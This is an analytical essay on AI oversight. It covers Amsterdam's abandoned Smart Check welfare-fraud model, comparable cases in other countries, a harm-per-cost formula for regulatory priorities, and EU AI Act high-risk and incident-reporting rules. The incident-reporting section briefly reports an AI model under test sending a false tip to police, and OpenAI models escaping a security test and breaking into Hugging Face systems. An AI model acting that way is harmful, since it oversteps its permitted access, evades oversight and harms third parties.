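### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications to select which needed investigation. The city hoped to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not nationality, age or gender. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each fact contributes to the score.

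A high score led to human review, not automatic rejection. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a process in which one employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. An investigation was still a burden, because officials could ask for bank statements or visit applicants' homes, and payment could be delayed.

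The city's data protection officer, its privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, objected in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables that the council had criticised, including age, but went ahead with the project.

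Amsterdam then tested the model for bias, which can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
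| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No model could have made all four measures equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged the same share of each whole group, it would have wrongly flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, because they made up a smaller share of their group. The 60% and 47% may reflect bias, since they depend on the judgment of city staff.

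To reduce the gap, the city trained the model with less weight on past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had merited investigation, and more weight on similar cases involving Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality.

The city then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

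Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. The city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison to settle the disagreement.

The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because the pilot may have been large enough to cast doubt on the model's fairness but too small to show which groups it treated worse. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and a difference of 18 could easily arise by chance.

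Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the checks contain the harm?

Amsterdam's tests probably limited the harm. The city stopped Smart Check after a few months and fewer than 1,600 applications, whereas Australia carried out more than a million reviews. But Smart Check was also less dangerous to begin with, because it screened new applications and could not issue debts, so the tests explain only part of the difference between the two cases.

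The checks that worked were also voluntary. No outside authority had to approve Smart Check or could be relied on to end it, and the expert reviews had supported it. The decisive evidence was the measured results of a live trial, and a politician was willing to end Smart Check because of them. This supports testing systems before full use, but is little evidence of what a regulator would have added.

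Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the task itself was unsuitable because past behaviour cannot show what a particular person will do. Also, when fraud is rare, most of the people a tool flags can be innocent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a tool catches 24 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 970. It would flag 121 people, 97 of them wrongly, so 80% of its flags would be false. For most flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 2.5% of honest applicants.

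However, human caseworkers have the same problem. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and the city's analysis suggested that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. At least one of the model's faults, flagging too many people, looked fixable. The city had trained it on a set of cases in which more than half merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the excess flags, but finds the change in bias harder to explain.

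The pilot therefore showed that this model was not ready, but it did not show that every model would fail. When the city abandoned it, applicants went back to a human process with its own biases, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases. Stopping the software prevented one source of harm, but it does not establish that applicants were better off.

De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not claimed them. A mistake would then usually lead the city to send an unnecessary letter instead of investigating someone. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it may be better to focus on preventing fraud in the first place.

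### Recent cases in Britain, Denmark and France

In 2025 Britain had a failure similar to Robodebt, when its tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families. Border records suggested they had left the country and not come back, but the records missed many return journeys. Families who had only been on holiday had to prove they still lived in Britain. As in Australia, the agency treated a mismatch between two sets of records as evidence against the person. After press coverage and complaints, HMRC apologised and changed its procedure within weeks, far sooner than Australia did.

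Denmark uses an algorithm called Really Single to look for people who claim extra benefits as single adults but may live with a partner. An Amnesty International investigation described by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, found that the algorithm's criteria include "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. People who had been under investigation told Amnesty of constant fear. Their accounts show that being investigated can itself do harm, but they don't show how often the algorithm is wrong.

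In France, campaigners are taking the national family benefits agency, CNAF, to court over a scoring algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. The EU AI Act's main duties for benefit assessment have not yet taken effect. Until CNAF or a court releases the model's results by group, nobody can say whether it is more or less biased than the one Amsterdam abandoned.

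## Proposals for where oversight effort should go

Regulators have limited staff and money. An inspector who spends a month auditing a French benefits algorithm can't spend it testing surgical software or a chatbot. Weak checks in a field are therefore not enough reason to send another inspector there. The decision also depends on how much harm the extra work would prevent and what it would cost.

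### The benefit of one more rule

A simple formula combines these considerations:

benefit per unit of cost = exposure × harm rate × severity × share of harm prevented ÷ cost

The harm rate here is the rate that remains under existing checks. Severity puts different harms on one scale. The share prevented is the fraction of the remaining harm that a new rule would stop.

In a hypothetical comparison, landlords' screening reports face no checks, and a typical error delays a renter's move by a few weeks. Surgical software has passed a regulator's review but occasionally causes a serious injury. A delayed move counts as 1 point of harm and a serious injury as 500. A new rule for either use would cost $10 million a year.

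| | Screening reports | Surgical software |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harms per year | 100,000 | 100 |
| Points per harm | 1 | 500 |
| Share a new rule would prevent | 30% | 10% |
| Points prevented per year | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Points prevented per $1 million | 3,000 | 500 |

The screening rule prevents six times as much harm per dollar as the surgical rule, even though an injury is 500 times as bad as a delayed move. If the city enforced the screening rule as weakly as New York City enforced its audit law for hiring software, so that it prevented 3% of the harm instead of 30%, the rule's benefit would fall to 300 points per $1 million. The surgical rule would then be the better choice, as it is whenever the screening rule prevents less than 5% of the harm.

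A different view of severity could also reverse this result. If an injury were as bad as more than 3,000 delayed moves, the surgical rule would be better than even a well-enforced screening rule. No database can show how many delayed moves are as bad as one injury, because that depends on how people value different harms.

The formula applies to adding new effort, not to moving existing effort. If surgical injuries would be 20 times as common without the current review, that review prevents 1,900 injuries a year, worth 950,000 points. New money would do the most good in screening, but moving the surgical reviewers there could lead to many more surgical injuries.

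### Four views on priorities

One argument for extending checks to areas that lack them is that a first inspection usually finds more problems than a tenth one. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes that New York extend incident reporting beyond the largest models and judge risk by how independently an AI system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that British recruitment and benefits administration lacked a dedicated regulator also supports extending checks.

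The main difficulty is that nobody knows the harm rate in most of these gaps, so a new rule might cost a lot and prevent little harm. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

Others would keep most oversight effort on the uses that could cause the most serious harm, because good regulation may be the reason incidents are few. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the AI Act's high-risk list, comes close to this view. Under the act, the Commission can add a use only if its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not weaken protection overall, so a year with few incidents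 is not enough.

But incident counts alone can't justify spending on oversight, because supporters can read a low count as proof that the checks work and a high count as proof that more are needed. They need evidence that the checks prevented harm, such as faulty products that a regulator rejected. That evidence is modest for American medical devices. Even strong evidence would only justify keeping the current checks, because a further check might add little.

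A third group wants governments to enforce existing law before they write more. The Commission takes a similar approach to bans, considering a new one only if other EU laws leave a gap. It noted that consumer law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, may already apply to addictive design. New York City's experience also suggests that a new law does little without inspectors.

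Existing law often depends on complaints, however, so it misses harms that people can't detect. Governments can also stop enforcing old laws, as American agencies have done with disparate impact. The European Commission accepts that other EU laws approach AI from different angles and might not cover the whole risk.

The fourth proposal is to regulate general-purpose models directly. One model can run inside thousands of products, so correcting it once could help job applicants, patients and borrowers together. ChatGPT's replies about suicide improved across millions of conversations after OpenAI changed the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to fully enforce its rules on the most advanced models, with fines and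 removal from the market if necessary. They also want officials to be able to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations.

The letter is about cyberattacks and loss of control, and its remedy would help less in hiring or welfare. A model's developer can't see where an employer sets the cut-off score or what an agency does to someone it suspects of fraud. Robodebt used averages and Earnest used a hand-built scorecard, so rules for general-purpose models would have covered neither. Matias and Zhang add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are unlikely to see incidents.

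### The EU's high-risk list

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of a legislature choosing among these priorities. It treats a system as high-risk if the system is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or if the act's Annex III lists its use. The list covers eight areas and includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance. European lawmakers therefore gave priority to several uses that face few checks in the United States.

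Tenant screening is not clearly on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Most chatbots for emotional support are not on it either, although those that meet the definition of a medical device count as one. One EU country asked the Commission whether the remaining chatbots should be high-risk. The Commission replied that bans on harmful manipulation and the duty to tell users they are talking to AI already cover part of the problem, and that it would monitor the rest.

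European developers may find it harder than American ones to avoid strict rules by labeling their products as not for high-risk uses. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes draft guidelines under which developers avoid the rules only if their marketing and technical examples, as well as their terms of service, exclude those uses. The final wording could differ from the draft the briefing describes.

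### The exemption that providers can claim

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider, usually the company that develops the system, may decide that it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
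- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting how well they will work. The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table might therefore qualify, but software that scores applicants would not, because it profiles them.

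Paul Weiss reports that the draft guidelines describe the exemption as narrow and treat an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps with some independence, as a single system. A company therefore could not exempt a hiring agent by splitting it into parts that read CVs, compare them and write the shortlist.

No authority has to approve a provider's decision to claim the exemption. The provider must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. This creates more of a record than New York City's hiring law, under which an employer can decide in private that the law doesn't apply. But the record covers only providers that claim the exemption, because a company that thinks its product was never on the list has nothing to register.

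### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU published in July 2026, kept hiring, credit and welfare on the list but delayed the main duties that apply to them. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting these duties six months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

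| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

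A lack of standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so standards make compliance cheaper and easier to check. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

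The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that use the exemption. After the EU's data protection authorities objected, Parliament and the Council kept registration in a shorter form. Without it, national authorities would have had no public list of the systems whose providers had exempted themselves.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a CV filter in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the main duties. Timing the launch to avoid those duties would be regulatory arbitrage. The exemption helps less with products that need frequent redesign.

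Public authorities must comply with these duties by August 2030, even for systems whose design hasn't changed. A welfare agency could therefore run an existing fraud model for almost four more years without being subject to them.

Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they delayed the duties without reducing the burden. Someone who thinks the duties are useful could object to the delay itself. The duties were due to apply to listed uses in August 2026, so applicants and borrowers will go another 16 months without whatever protection the duties provide.

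Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Certain organisations will have to complete an assessment before they use a listed system, and they will have to send the results to the authorities.

### What the Commission's review found

For its May 2026 review, the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor had listed between January 2024 and May 2025. It gave only rough proportions because news summaries often lacked the facts needed to classify an incident. The last three shares below follow from its figures.

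| How the Commission classified the incident | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half |
| AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10% |
| Banned practices, or practices serious enough to consider banning | 20% |
| Areas on the high-risk list | 10% |
| Missing AI labels, or risks that had not caused harm | About 10% |

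Listed areas accounted for only about one incident in ten. The high-risk tier has a larger share in the MIT AI Risk Repository, 26%, but still a minority. Many recorded incidents are copyright disputes, privacy violations, military uses or deepfakes, which the high-risk tier was never meant to cover.

These shares don't show that the list is wrong. Legislators chose the uses based on how likely and how serious the harm is, and a rare use can be dangerous without producing many incidents. If 10% of AI systems were high-risk and caused 26% of incidents, the average high-risk system would cause about three times as many incidents as the average other system.

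Widening the class to cover more incidents might not prevent them either, because fraudsters would ignore the duties it imposes. A ban on selling certain tools, or action by banks and platforms, could do more against fraud. The review did find that the bans failed to cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate deepfakes, a gap the Omnibus has since filled.

An unlisted use that does as much harm per decision as a listed one would be better evidence against the list. Tenant screening is a plausible example. The Commission left the high-risk list unchanged but flagged tenant screening for monitoring, along with companion chatbots, debt collection and several kinds of insurance. It also noted requests for clearer wording on welfare and social housing.

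Support for the current list was weaker than the Commission's summary suggests. Of the 547 people and organisations that answered its consultation, about 20% suggested additions. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Many national governments saw no need for changes, mostly because they thought it was too early to judge rules that did not yet apply.

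The Commission says it needs data on actual harm before it expands the act's list of high-risk uses. News reports are unlikely to provide those data for tenant screening, and the act's duty to report serious incidents won't either, because it covers only high-risk systems. A use can therefore stay off the list for lack of data that providers have to report only for uses already on it.

### Who has to report an incident

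*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. Providers usually have up to 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an organisation that uses the system must take over the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer it within 24 hours.

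The article formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to listed uses until December 2027, so it will probably change little before then.

| | EU, Article 73 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | A few developers of frontier models |
| Events covered | Deaths, serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights, among others | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, among others |
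| Would a discriminatory CV filter count? | Yes, if it breaches fundamental rights | No |

The EU law is the only one of the three that could reveal much about hiring, credit or welfare, but its deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination. A crash is obvious at once, while the provider of a hiring system may never learn that it ranked older applicants at the bottom, because employers hold the results.

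A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also does little about slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The company could have met a 15-day limit even though it told the police more than two months after the tip.

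The American state laws can fail to cover serious incidents, even at companies they regulate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, which host a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so a cheaper model could cause similar damage without being covered.

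OpenAI did notify the EU, which has separate reporting rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

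### Wider reporting and what it would cost

GovAI wants compulsory reports to include near misses and incidents during training or internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on which records developers must keep, and checks that they have fixed the fault. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation that uses it, and would have the state build tools that make reporting cheaper.

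Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance that lets developers share near misses as well as incidents involving AI agents. Hoefer, who describes the guidance, thinks such reports could show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. In a welfare office, a near miss might be a false fraud flag that an employee overturned before anyone stopped the payment. Robodebt and MiDAS produced many errors that a record of near misses could have exposed early.

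Hoefer notes that a candid report that helps engineers prevent the next failure may also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. GovAI therefore suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early. But too much protection could leave injured people without the evidence they need for compensation.

Wider reporting also takes staff time. If the hypothetical screening companies had to report all 100,000 of their yearly errors and an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time jobs. Companies that already report to another regulator might have to file twice, though Article 73 limits this duplication by requiring some of them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Without figures on exposure, the reports couldn't be used to calculate a harm rate, which is also a weakness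 of the FDA's reports on medical devices.

For common errors, checking a random sample could take less work than collecting every report. Suppose the regulator knows only that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 screening reports cause harm. The new screening rule could then prevent anywhere from 300 to 15,000 points per $1 million, compared with 500 for the surgical rule, so the regulator can't tell which to choose. Officials could compare 2,000 screening reports with court files and contact the renters whose reports were wrong. At half an hour per report, this would take 1,000 hours. If 20 of the 2,000 had caused harm, the true rate would probably lie between 0.6% and 1.5%, and the screening rule would prevent at least 1,800 points per $1 million. This estimate depends on the rule preventing 30% of the harm, which officials could test by introducing it in some cities before others.
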